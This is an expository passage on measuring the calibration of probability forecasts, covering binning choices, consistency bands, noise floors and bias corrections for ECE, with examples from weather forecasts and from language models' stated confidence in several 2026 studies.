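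Fitting and scoring the relabelling on the same outcomes also inflates MCB. If a forecaster gives a 30% forecast only once, the observed frequency for that forecast must be 0% or 100%, so even an ideal forecaster will usually have some measured miscalibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends fitting the relabelling on one part of the data and scoring it on another.

### Consistency bands

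In the six-day curve, it rained on both days with a forecast of 80% or more. If those forecasts of 80% and 90% were perfectly calibrated, it would rain on both days 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, so the gap at the top of the diagram is not evidence of an error. A consistency band shows how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance.

The Weather Channel's forecasts had hundreds or thousands of cases at each stated value, so a simple formula gave the band. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a more general method based on simulation, which works with any choice of bins. Dimitriadis and Jordan, in *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, the manual for the CORP software, apply it to pooled curves. For Niamey, the steps are:

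1. Draw 92 days at random from the original 92, allowing repeats, and keep their forecasts.
2. Discard the real outcomes and simulate new ones that match the forecasts, so that a day with a 30% forecast has a 30% chance of rain.
3. Run the pooling algorithm on the simulated outcomes and record the curve.
4. Repeat many times (100 by default) and, at each forecast value, mark the range that contains the middle 90% of the curves.

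The band lies around the diagonal because the simulated forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If the measured curve goes outside the band, chance is a less likely explanation for its deviation from the diagonal. A confidence band lies around the measured curve and shows where the true curve might be. To produce one, the software simulates outcomes from the pooled frequencies instead of the stated forecasts.

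Bins with few forecasts have very wide bands. When 92 forecasts go into ten bins, the average bin holds about nine. For nine forecasts of 25%, the 90% band runs from no wet days to four, or from 0% to 44%.

The 90% band applies to each forecast value separately. With ten independent bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would stay inside all ten bands only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so one point slightly outside is weak evidence of miscalibration. A single test of the whole curve avoids this problem. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) calculates the miscalibration term for each simulated data set and counts how many of these terms are no larger than the term for the real data. If the count is r out of m simulations, the p-value is 1 − r/(m + 1). For example, a count of 980 out of 999 gives a p-value of 0.02.

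### Falling curves and dependent forecasts

We can reasonably assume that the true calibration curve for rain forecasts never falls. That assumption may fail for a language model, whose confidence may be less well informed. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 answers right at 70% confidence but only 60 of 100 right at 90% confidence, perhaps because its confidence is highest on trick questions.

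| Answer confidence | Actually right | CORP curve |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 60% | 70% |

CORP merges the two groups. The model then appears perfectly calibrated at 70% confidence, although it was underconfident by 10 points. At 90%, it appears overconfident by 20 points instead of the actual 30. The miscalibration term is 0.04, compared with 0.05 if the groups are kept separate. The discrimination term is zero, so the decomposition does not show that accuracy was lower at higher confidence.

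If each confidence value has enough cases, plotting the unpooled frequencies beside the CORP curve will show any fall in observed frequency as confidence rises. An AUROC below 0.5 also means that the frequency falls somewhere, but the AUROC can still be above 0.5 when there is a fall.

Real falls are hard to distinguish from chance in small samples. In KalshiBench, 72% of the events that Claude Opus 4.5 put at 60–70% happened, but only 54% of those it put at 70–80%. Applying the algorithm to the ten published bins would merge these two, which hold 53 forecasts in total, into one with a frequency of 64%. If the true frequency were 64% in both bins, a fall this large would occur about one time in ten, and there are nine pairs of neighbouring bins in which it could happen. It is probably right to smooth out this fall, but pooling would also smooth out a real one of the same size.

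Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands, like the simpler ones for The Weather Channel, assume that forecasts are independent, or at least that their order does not matter. In the extreme case where the days came in consecutive pairs with identical forecasts and weather, 92 days would carry only as much information as 46, and the band should be about 1.4 times as wide. Pinson (2009) developed consistency bars that account for such serial correlation. Forecasting questions for language models can also be dependent, for example if several concern the same election or tournament. KalshiBench keeps at most two questions from each series, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

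Evaluators who doubt that the curve rises can use a plot that doesn't assume this and needs no bins. In *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index*, Tygert (2024) explains that averaging over a wider range reduces noise but hides detail, and recommends plotting running totals instead. Evaluators sort the forecasts, add up outcome minus forecast from the lowest forecast to the highest, and divide each running total by the total number of forecasts. The line stays roughly level where the forecasts are calibrated, falls where they are too high and rises where they are too low. In the example above, it falls to −0.05 over the hundred forecasts of 82% and climbs back to zero over the hundred forecasts of 88%. A single bin from 80% to 90% shows only the final zero, because the two errors cancel.

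## Language models that state only a few round numbers

When asked to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, a language model uses three of the 101 possible replies most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, put 3,136 questions to six models. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. After each answer, the model stated its confidence.

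| Model | Commonest number | Share of replies | Right when it gave that number | Share of the three commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |

Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers. Between 89% and 97% of the replies were multiples of five, although only 21 of the 101 possible numbers are. When the prompt set the range at 0 to 73, so that the top was no longer a round number, 71% to 83% of the replies were still multiples of five. When the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty, the models still gave numbers near 100 instead of spreading their replies over the new range.

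Dai and Wang suggest that round numbers are common in training text and that models reproduce them. They found that two open models put over 90% of the probability of their most likely replies on multiples of five. This shows that the preference exists before a number is chosen, but not where it came from.

The accuracy figures in the table may be unreliable. For all six models, accuracy at the most common confidence number is exactly four points lower on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points lower again on TruthfulQA. Measured results are rarely this regular, and the models' overall accuracy does not follow the same pattern. The paper also gives GPT-5.2's ten-bin ECE on MMLU as 0.07 in one table and 0.082 in two others.

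### Piles at the edge of a bin

Rounding gives many answers exactly the same stated confidence, and these ties make binned measurements of calibration less reliable, even though rounding is not itself a calibration error.

When a model states only a few round numbers, ECE becomes unreliable because it is sensitive to where the bin edges fall. If forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, moving an edge slightly transfers only a few of them to the next bin. If hundreds of answers share the same stated confidence, moving an edge past that value transfers them all at once. Dai and Wang argue that the unreliability arises because most of the bins are empty or nearly so, but empty bins don't affect ECE, which weights each bin by its count.

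Stated confidences that are multiples of five often fall exactly on the edge between two bins. With ten equal-width bins, for example, 90% is an edge, and programs differ on whether they put a stated 90% in the bin below or the bin above.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 200 | 160 = 80% | +5 |
| 90% | 400 | 380 = 95% | −5 |
| 95% | 400 | 340 = 85% | +10 |

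If the program counts 90% in the lower bin, the 90s join the 85s and their errors partly cancel:

ECE = (|200 × 5 − 400 × 5| + 400 × 10) / 1,000 = 5 points

If it counts 90% in the upper bin, they join the 95s instead:

ECE = (200 × 5 + |−400 × 5 + 400 × 10|) / 1,000 = 3 points

With fifteen bins, there are edges at 80%, 86.7% and 93.3%, so each pile has its own bin and the ECE is 7 points. All three calculations use the same answers.

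For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. The ECE rises by 24% from ten bins to twenty, although their text puts the rise at about 13%. For Llama 4 Maverick, it rises by 26%, from 0.115 to 0.145. Going from ten bins to twenty splits each bin in half, which can never lower the ECE.

### A scale from 0 to 20

Dai and Wang recommend replacing the 0–100 scale with one from 0 to 20. On that scale, 95% becomes 19, which is not a round number. The ECE fell for all six models, including from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also depended less on the number of bins, rising by 14% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Llama 4 Maverick when the number of bins went from ten to twenty.

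However, the measured improvement depends on the choice of bins. The same paper compares ten equal-width bins with ten equal-count bins on MMLU.

| Model | Scale | ECE, equal-width | ECE, equal-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

In Dai and Wang's results, the 0–20 scale lowers the ECE by about 3 points with equal-width bins but by only 0.3 points with equal-count bins, which is negligible for 1,000 questions. This casts doubt on their view that binning does not drive the result, which they based on the scale staying ahead with ten, fifteen and twenty equal-width bins.

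The equal-count figures may also be wrong. On the 0–100 scale, equal-count binning probably groups GPT-5.2's rare low numbers into one or two very wide bins, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

### Piles cut into parts

Equal-count bins can also raise the ECE, because they split a large pile of answers with the same stated confidence across several bins. Since the confidence is the same, it can't determine which answer goes into which bin.

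Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 400 answers and is right on exactly 360 of them. Taken as one group, these answers have no gap between confidence and accuracy. Bins of 100 answers, the size used for Humanity's Last Exam, split them into four groups, which might contain 94, 87, 91 and 88 right answers. The gaps are then 4, 3, 1 and 2 points, so the measured ECE is 2.5 points, all of it due to how the answers happened to be split.

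For a perfectly calibrated pile, the average chance gap in a part with n answers is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Cutting a pile into four therefore doubles the error that chance produces, and cutting it into nine triples it.

The effect disappears if the whole pile has a large error. If only 280 of the 400 answers are right, the four parts might contain 74, 67, 71 and 68 right answers. Their gaps from the stated 90% are 16, 23, 19 and 22 points, which average 20 points, the same as the gap for the whole pile, because accuracy is below the stated confidence in every part. Cutting piles therefore inflates the measured error most for well-calibrated models.

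Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested newer models in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. In September 2026, they had 19 language models label texts for attributes such as politeness, stance and empathy, and state their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. They compared these models with Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and with two small open models of the same kind. The figures below are medians over 15 tasks with at most 500 texts each.

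| Model | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 15 equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.055 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.154 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.269 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

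Equal-count bins double Sonnet 5's ECE but hardly affect Jev's. Jev's probabilities are nearly continuous, so the bin boundaries split few groups of tied predictions. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that part of the Claude models' advantage under equal-width bins comes from their use of a few round numbers.

The twenty-bin column suggests a different reading. Its bins are 5 points wide, so almost every multiple of five has its own bin. If Sonnet 5 stated only multiples of five, finer bins would have almost nothing left to separate, and 0.075 would be close to its full measured error. The additional 0.08 in the equal-count figure would then come from splitting answers with the same stated confidence across bins, and that figure would be the misleading one. Equal-count bins could reveal a hidden error only if the model also stated many numbers in between, such as 92 and 94.

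Chance probably does not account for the whole rise. In a task with 500 texts, fifteen equal-count bins hold about 33 answers each. For a calibrated model that is right 70% of the time, chance gaps in bins of that size average about 6 points, and Sonnet 5's ECE rose by 8. The order of the texts could explain the rest. Sorting programs often leave tied items in the order of the original file. If a file lists all the polite messages before all the rude ones, each part of a pile contains mostly one kind of message, and a model that is better at recognising rudeness will be much more accurate in some parts than in others.

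On 55% of the texts, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number, which Ibrahim and Zaki treat as a refusal to estimate. Its bins therefore held less than half as many answers as the other models' bins and had larger chance gaps.

The order of the models is only broadly stable across binning choices, although Ibrahim and Zaki describe it as stable. Between fifteen equal-width and fifteen equal-count bins, the rank correlation over all 22 models is 0.96, where 1 would mean identical orders. But Sonnet 5 drops from third place to sixth, behind Jev, and DeepSeek V3.2 drops from eleventh to fifteenth. With ten equal-width bins, Sonnet 5 overtakes Fable 5.1.

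One of these changes affects the study's main comparison. Before collecting the data, Ibrahim and Zaki registered the hypothesis that Jev would have a lower calibration error than all 19 language models. Three of the models had a lower error than Jev with equal-width bins, and two did with equal-count bins, as they acknowledge in their main text. The hypothesis fails either way, but whether Jev is better calibrated than Sonnet 5 depends on the bins.

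### When every bin errs in the same direction

GPT-5.6 Terra's median ECE is 0.2158 under all four schemes. A short proof shows that the schemes give the same ECE whenever a model is overconfident in every bin.

Let gₖ = fₖ − oₖ be the gap in bin k, the mean stated probability minus the observed frequency. If no gap is negative, |gₖ| = gₖ, and

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × gₖ = Σ (nₖ/N) × fₖ − Σ (nₖ/N) × oₖ

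The first sum on the right is the mean of all the stated probabilities, and the second is the overall frequency of the event. Their difference is the signed gap, which does not involve bins. If no gap is positive, every sign is reversed and the ECE equals minus the signed gap. In both cases

ECE = |mean stated probability − overall frequency|

The ECE is the same for any choice of bins in which all the gaps have the same sign. An evaluator does not have to try every choice to check this. If every distinct stated value is too high on average, then so is every bin that keeps answers with the same stated value together, and all such binnings give the same ECE. Splitting answers that share a stated value between bins can change the ECE only if that value is too low on average for one of the parts.

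When the bins' gaps have mixed signs, merging bins can lower the ECE, but not below the absolute signed gap. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts in KalshiBench have an ECE of 12.0 points and an absolute signed gap of 3.9 points, so merging could lower their ECE by at most 8.1 points.

Merging bins can lower the RMS calibration error even when it leaves the ECE unchanged. For example, two bins of equal size with gaps of 10 and 30 points in the same direction have an ECE of 20 points, whether or not the evaluator merges them. Their RMS calibration error falls from 22.4 points to 20 when they are merged.

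*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports results for Laya Typed-Decisions, a small classifier that chooses between fixed answers to questions about invoices, security incidents and other office matters. On 2,000 such decisions, its mean confidence was 55.3%, but it agreed with the reference answers 76.7% of the time. It was underconfident in every bin, so the ECE was 0.21423 with ten, fifteen and twenty equal-width bins and with equal-count bins. Ties did not cause the identical ECEs, since the confidences took 1,767 different values.

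An ECE that stays the same under every binning is a reliable measure of the size of the error, but it does not show the direction. The model's documentation gives an ECE of 0.213 and a warning not to treat the model's confidence as calibrated. Nandakishore interprets the warning as a concern about overconfidence, but the model was underconfident. Its default settings flattened probabilities that should have been sharpened. After Nandakishore fitted one correction parameter on half of the cases, the ECE on the other half fell from 0.204 to 0.037.

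The same equality appears in *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026), which tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in the hidden words of a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On 400 mathematics problems, its mean token confidence was 98.8% and its accuracy was 56.0%. The difference and the ECE were both 42.8 points. With typing errors in the questions, mean confidence was 98.2% and accuracy was 37.3%. The ECE was 61.0 points, which matches the difference except for rounding. The agreement is less surprising than Laya's, because confidences this close to 100% nearly all fall in the top bin.

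### Stated confidence against token confidence

If large errors are mostly in the same direction, the choice of bins should rarely decide a comparison between badly calibrated scores. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this prediction along with the effects of several other measurement choices. They compared the confidence a model states with the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, across 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only how they measured the rest.

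Replacing the ten-bin ECE with three other estimators, including ones that smooth the curve instead of binning, changed the difference between the two scores by only 0.5 to 2.7 points on average. Using different text before the answer when reading its token probability changed the difference by 28.7 points.

The token probability of an answer depends on what comes before it. A chat model that normally replies in full sentences may give little probability to "Canberra" alone as the start of a reply, but it gives far more if the prompt has just asked for a short guess. Kim and Kang measured the probability of the same answer after both kinds of prompt. After the bare question, average token confidence was 14.9%, below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it was 73.2%, above accuracy in all 20. Changing the prompt reversed which score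 was better calibrated in 8 combinations, by more than chance would explain.

The change also improved how well token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of the stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The choice of bins does not affect these values, because AUROC is computed without binning.

Other decisions had effects between these extremes. When the token probability was read after the bare question, a stricter rule for grading answers changed the difference in ECE by 18.1 points, and a different way of combining the tokens' probabilities changed it by 5.4 points.

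For these models, the prompt and the grading rule deserve more attention than the bins. But most of them have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their stated confidence had an average ECE of 43 points. A change of 2 points hardly matters against an error that large, but it is almost a third of Claude Opus 5's ECE in the annotation study, which was about 7 points.

### One bin for each stated value

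Weather services issue rain probabilities from a fixed list, so each value is its own bin, as in the forecasts Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied in 1977. The Weather Channel's forecasts therefore needed no bin edges, and the 30% forecasts could not cancel out the large error at 20%.

The approach works well for the numbers a language model states most often. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for about 1,320 of the 3,136 questions. If those answers had been perfectly calibrated and independent, there would have been a 99% chance that between 93.5% and 96.5% of them were right. Only 85% were right, so the model was clearly overconfident when it stated 95, and this result does not depend on the choice of bins.

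Giving each stated confidence value its own bin works poorly for rare values. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 used 23 different values, and three of them covered 83% of the 1,000 answers. The other twenty had about eight answers each. Even if those twenty values were calibrated and the model were right 70% of the time at each, chance differences between confidence and accuracy would add about 2 points to the ECE. Evaluators can merge neighbouring rare values and keep each common value in its own bin. CORP also keeps answers with the same stated confidence together.

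Unlike a weather service, which decides in advance which probabilities its forecasters can state, a model has a list of values that can only be seen in its replies and that changes with the prompt. Different models also favour different numbers, so there are few values that all of them use often enough to compare. The 0–20 scale is closer to a forecaster's list because it allows only 21 values, although models may still favour a few of them. Using one bin per value is useless for scores like Laya's, which have almost as many distinct values as decisions.

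Finally, how often answers given with the same stated confidence are right can vary with the questions. When GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA, if these suspiciously regular figures are correct. How often precipitation followed The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts likewise varied with region and season. Giving 95 its own bin keeps its errors from mixing with those at 90 or 100, but the accuracy in that bin still depends on the mix of questions.

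## A model's odds of proving 87 conjectures: bins with very few cases

Before ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra tried to resolve 87 open mathematical conjectures, it gave its probability of resolving each one. These probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine conjectures, or 10.3%. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) sorts the forecasts into five bands, and the top two contain eight problems and one problem respectively. The overall error is large enough to see without bins. Chance has a much larger effect on the results within such small bands, and it also inflates the ECE of any model tested on a few hundred questions.

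### How the model chose its own test

Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces with differential equations. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of resolving each one in one or two focused sessions. It drew up the list on 12 August 2026, stated its probabilities, and worked on the problems until 1 September with web search, computation and other copies of itself as reviewers. A complete proof or a counterexample counted as a success. All nine successes have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, though some of them assume geometric results without proving them.

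Thirteen of the 100 problems were excluded. Six already had published solutions, and the model had solved two others while making the list. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. For the last two, the model found answers that worked only because the wording left out a condition. The exclusions change the ECE only slightly, from 0.494 for all 100 problems to 0.513 for the remaining 87.

No band lies below 50% because that was the minimum forecast allowed. The plot covers the same range as a folded diagram, but there were no low forecasts to fold. About half of the 42 forecasts in the lowest band were exactly 50%. The model had to list 100 problems, which may have led it to raise some forecasts to that minimum.

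### What the five bands establish

| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Solved | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) | 1–16% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) | 1–25% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) | 6–41% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) | 14–69% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 0–79% |

The stated probabilities implied 53.67 successes. Khaitan and colleagues calculate that if the probabilities had been calibrated and the problems independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would have been about 10⁻²⁴. The problems were not independent, because one argument solved two of them and another solved three. But even if the 87 problems carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the 95% interval for the success rate would end at about 23%, far below the mean stated probability of 61.7%. The stated probabilities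 were too high in every band, so the ECE equals the signed gap of 51.3 points, and merging bands would not change it.

Most of this error must be overprediction. If the model were only overconfident, its forecasts near 50% would have come true about half the time, but those averaging 52.5% came true 5% of the time. The data don't show what probabilities the model would have given to problems it thought it was unlikely to solve, or how often it would have solved them.

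It is less certain that the model's success rate rose with its stated chance. The model solved 6 of the 26 problems that it rated at 70% or more and 3 of the other 61. If the problems were independent, chance alone would favour the higher-rated ones this strongly about 2% of the time. However, the six successes came from only four arguments. The AUROC was 0.714, but when Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems from a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also did not record how much effort went into each problem, so they cannot rule out that the model worked harder on those it rated highly.

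Above 80%, the shape of the curve depends on nine problems. One more success would have moved the 80–89% point from 38% to 50%. Two of the five failures in that band were the pentagon and hexagon versions of the same conjecture. The drop to zero in the top band means very little, because that band contains only one problem and its success rate could only be 0% or 100%.

### An interval for three successes in eight

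The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. A 95% Wilson interval contains every true success rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed frequency o, where p itself determines the standard error:

|o − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends:

[ o + z²/2n ± z√(o(1 − o)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in eight, the interval is (0.375 + 0.240 ± 0.413)/1.480, or 13.7% to 69.4%. The mean stated chance of 82.5% is above this range, so even these eight problems are good evidence that the model was overconfident. But its error could be anywhere from 13 to 69 percentage points.

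The more familiar interval, o ± 1.96√(o(1 − o)/n), fails in small bands. It starts below zero for one success in 19 attempts and has no width for one failure in one attempt. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, reports simulations in which such intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely when a test had few questions, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Even Wilson's formula is unreliable for a single case. For the one failed attempt in the top band, it gives 0% to 79%, which excludes the stated 90%, although a calibrated 90% forecast fails one time in ten.

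### How much error chance produces

Suppose a bin holds n forecasts of p and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The observed frequency will still miss p by some amount, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the misses follow a normal distribution, their average size is

2 × ∫₀^∞ x × e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts at 80%, the share that come true has a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points and differs from 80% by an average of 7.1 points. Ten such bins therefore have a noise floor of about 0.07, which is the ECE expected from chance alone.

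The RMS calibration error has a noise floor too. Chance alone gives a bin of n forecasts an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. The bin's weight is n/N, so it adds p(1 − p)/N to the overall mean squared error, however many forecasts it holds. Kumar and colleagues found that the bias in the squared error grows in proportion to the number of bins.

Noise adds less to the measured calibration error when the forecasts are miscalibrated. In the next table, each bin has 20 forecasts of 80%, and the event's frequency varies.

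| True frequency | Real gap in points | Average measured gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 7.1 |
| 75% | 5 | 8.7 |
| 70% | 10 | 11.8 |
| 60% | 20 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 30 | 30.0 |

Once the real gap is several times σ, chance almost never reverses its sign, so positive and negative chance errors cancel on average. In the conjecture study, for example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same five bands would have an average ECE of about 8 points, but that does not mean that 8 of the model's 51 points are noise.

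*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect on a language model by drawing subsets of different sizes from 771 questions about gender stereotypes. The average ECE of DeepSeek-8B fell only from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500, because most of the error was real miscalibration. The standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 is too low because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 questions share most of their questions. Independent sets of 500 would have a standard deviation of about 0.038/√10, or 0.012.

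### Simulations in which the true error is known

With real data, nobody knows the true calibration error, so the bias of an estimate is hard to measure. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, solved this problem by simulating models. For each of ten image classifiers, they fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences and a smooth calibration curve to the accuracy. Together, the two curves determine the simulated model's true error exactly. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets of a given size from the curves, measured the calibration error of each, and compared the average with the true error. They call their measure ECE, but they square the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is an RMS calibration error.

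With 15 equal-width bins, the usual choice, the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Even with 5,000 answers, such a model could appear to have an error of 2 points. The formula for the noise floor gives a similar result. If the confidences are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, p(1 − p) averages 1/6, and the floor is √(15 × (1/6)/5,000), or 2.2 points. With 200 answers it is about 11 points. When Roelofs and colleagues simulated miscalibrated models with 200 answers, a measured error of 12 points could correspond to a true error of 5 or 8, depending on how the confidences were distributed. They conclude that reliably detecting an error of 2 points takes more than 10,000 answers, and that with fewer than 500, an error must exceed 10 points to be detected reliably.

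Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image collections. The classifiers were usually very confident, so equal-width binning put most answers in the top bin and left the others nearly empty. Equal-count bins may not keep this advantage for language models that state a few round numbers, because the simulated confidences were continuous and had no large groups of identical values for the bins to split.

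Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the last number of bins without a fall. The idea is that a fall is probably noise, a sign that the bins have become too small. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its calibration measurements.

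In the simulations, the method had less bias overall than the alternatives. But every simulated calibration curve rose steadily, so the method's main assumption was always true. If a language model's accuracy really falls at high confidence, the search would stop early and leave wide bins in which errors can cancel. The method also did less well for perfectly calibrated models, for which the best number of bins was four or fewer and the method tended to choose more.

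### Corrections from weather research

Meteorologists had dealt with the same bias a decade earlier. When they split the Brier score using fixed bins, the part that measures miscalibration, which they call reliability, is the square of the RMS calibration error. Ferro and Fricker's *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (2012) shows that the usual calculation overestimates this part. Jochen Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) shows that the usual calculation also overestimates how much recalibration could improve the forecasts.

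The correction subtracts an estimate of the noise from each squared gap:

corrected squared error = Σ (nₖ/N) × [ (fₖ − oₖ)² − oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1) ]

Dividing by nₖ − 1 instead of nₖ makes the subtracted term correct on average. For a calibrated bin of 20 forecasts at 80%, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.008, so their difference averages zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of forecasts needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to it.

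In the conjecture study, the correction lowers the RMS calibration error only from 51.7 to 51.1 points. It cannot adjust the top band, which has only one outcome, because variability cannot be estimated from one outcome and nₖ − 1 is zero. The formula in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) leaves such bins uncorrected. Ferro and Fricker show that no decomposition can be completely unbiased.

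The corrected value can also be negative, which is impossible for a squared error. For a well-calibrated forecaster, this happens on roughly half of all tests. Replacing negative values with zero brings back some of the upward bias, because it raises the low estimates without lowering the high ones.

The correction also doesn't reduce random variation. Siegert simulated 100 sets of 250 forecasts whose true squared error was 0.034. The uncorrected estimates were too high by 0.003 on average, and the correction removed most of that bias. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.012 both before and after the correction. An evaluator with only one test set would therefore still face random error about four times as large as the original bias.

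Subtraction cannot recover errors that cancelled inside a wide bin. The formula corrects the estimate of the binned error, which is at most the true error, so a corrected figure is more likely than an uncorrected one to fall below the true error. Also, if several problems succeed or fail together, oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1) understates the noise.

The ECE is harder to correct than the squared error because it uses absolute values, for which there is no equally simple formula. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new frequencies around the observed ones and subtracting the resulting increase in the ECE. They call the method a heuristic, and for a perfectly calibrated model it removes only part of the floor. The observed gaps already contain noise with standard deviation σ, and the simulation adds the same amount again. The combined standard deviation is √2 × σ, so the ECE rises by 41%, and subtracting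 that increase leaves 59% of the original floor. In the ten-bin example, the ECE would fall from 0.07 to about 0.04.

*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting the data to estimate the average absolute gap. An evaluator uses one part to decide whether the forecasts in each region are too high or too low, and the other to measure the signed gap in that direction. If the forecasts are calibrated, positive and negative gaps in the second part cancel out on average. Choosing the wrong direction lowers the estimate, so the method tends to understate the error. Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases for each step, which is a serious problem for a band of eight.

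### When the better model looks worse

Noise affects some models more than others. Suppose model A gives about 70% confidence on each of 200 questions and gets 70% of them right, while model B gives about 97% and gets 92% right. An evaluator sorts each model's answers into ten bins of 20.

| Model | Real error | Average ECE, 200 questions | Average ECE, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.080 | 0.026 |
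| B | 5 points | 0.061 | 0.050 |

With 200 questions, model A has the higher ECE on average even though it is perfectly calibrated, so the wrong order is not just bad luck in one test. A's noise floor is higher than B's because its answers are closer to even odds of being right, where outcomes vary most. If the two models' results are independent, B would have the lower ECE in roughly three tests out of four. With the correction for squared error, A would rank better in about two tests out of three. With 2,000 questions in ten bins, the uncorrected averages are in the right order.

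Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warn in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the bias depends on a model's accuracy, so the number of bins can change a ranking. In their own comparison of image classifiers, they divided 40,000 photographs into 100 equal-count bins of 400. A bin of that size still has a noise floor of about 1.6 points at 80% confidence and 0.9 at 95%. They report an ECE of about 1.8 points for each of three versions of one classifier, trained on between 1.3 million and 300 million images, and conclude that the amount of training data made no difference. Much of each ECE could come from the noise floor, which would hide small differences between the versions.

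The distortion is greatest when evaluators compare a model before and after recalibration, because successful recalibration removes the real error but leaves the noise. In the earlier example with 20 forecasts per bin, a recalibration that cuts the real gap from 10 points to zero lowers the measured gap only from 11.8 to 7.1, less than half of the real improvement. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, found that common estimators misjudge such improvements more on smaller test sets. They recommend measuring the change in a proper score such as the Brier score, which needs no bins.

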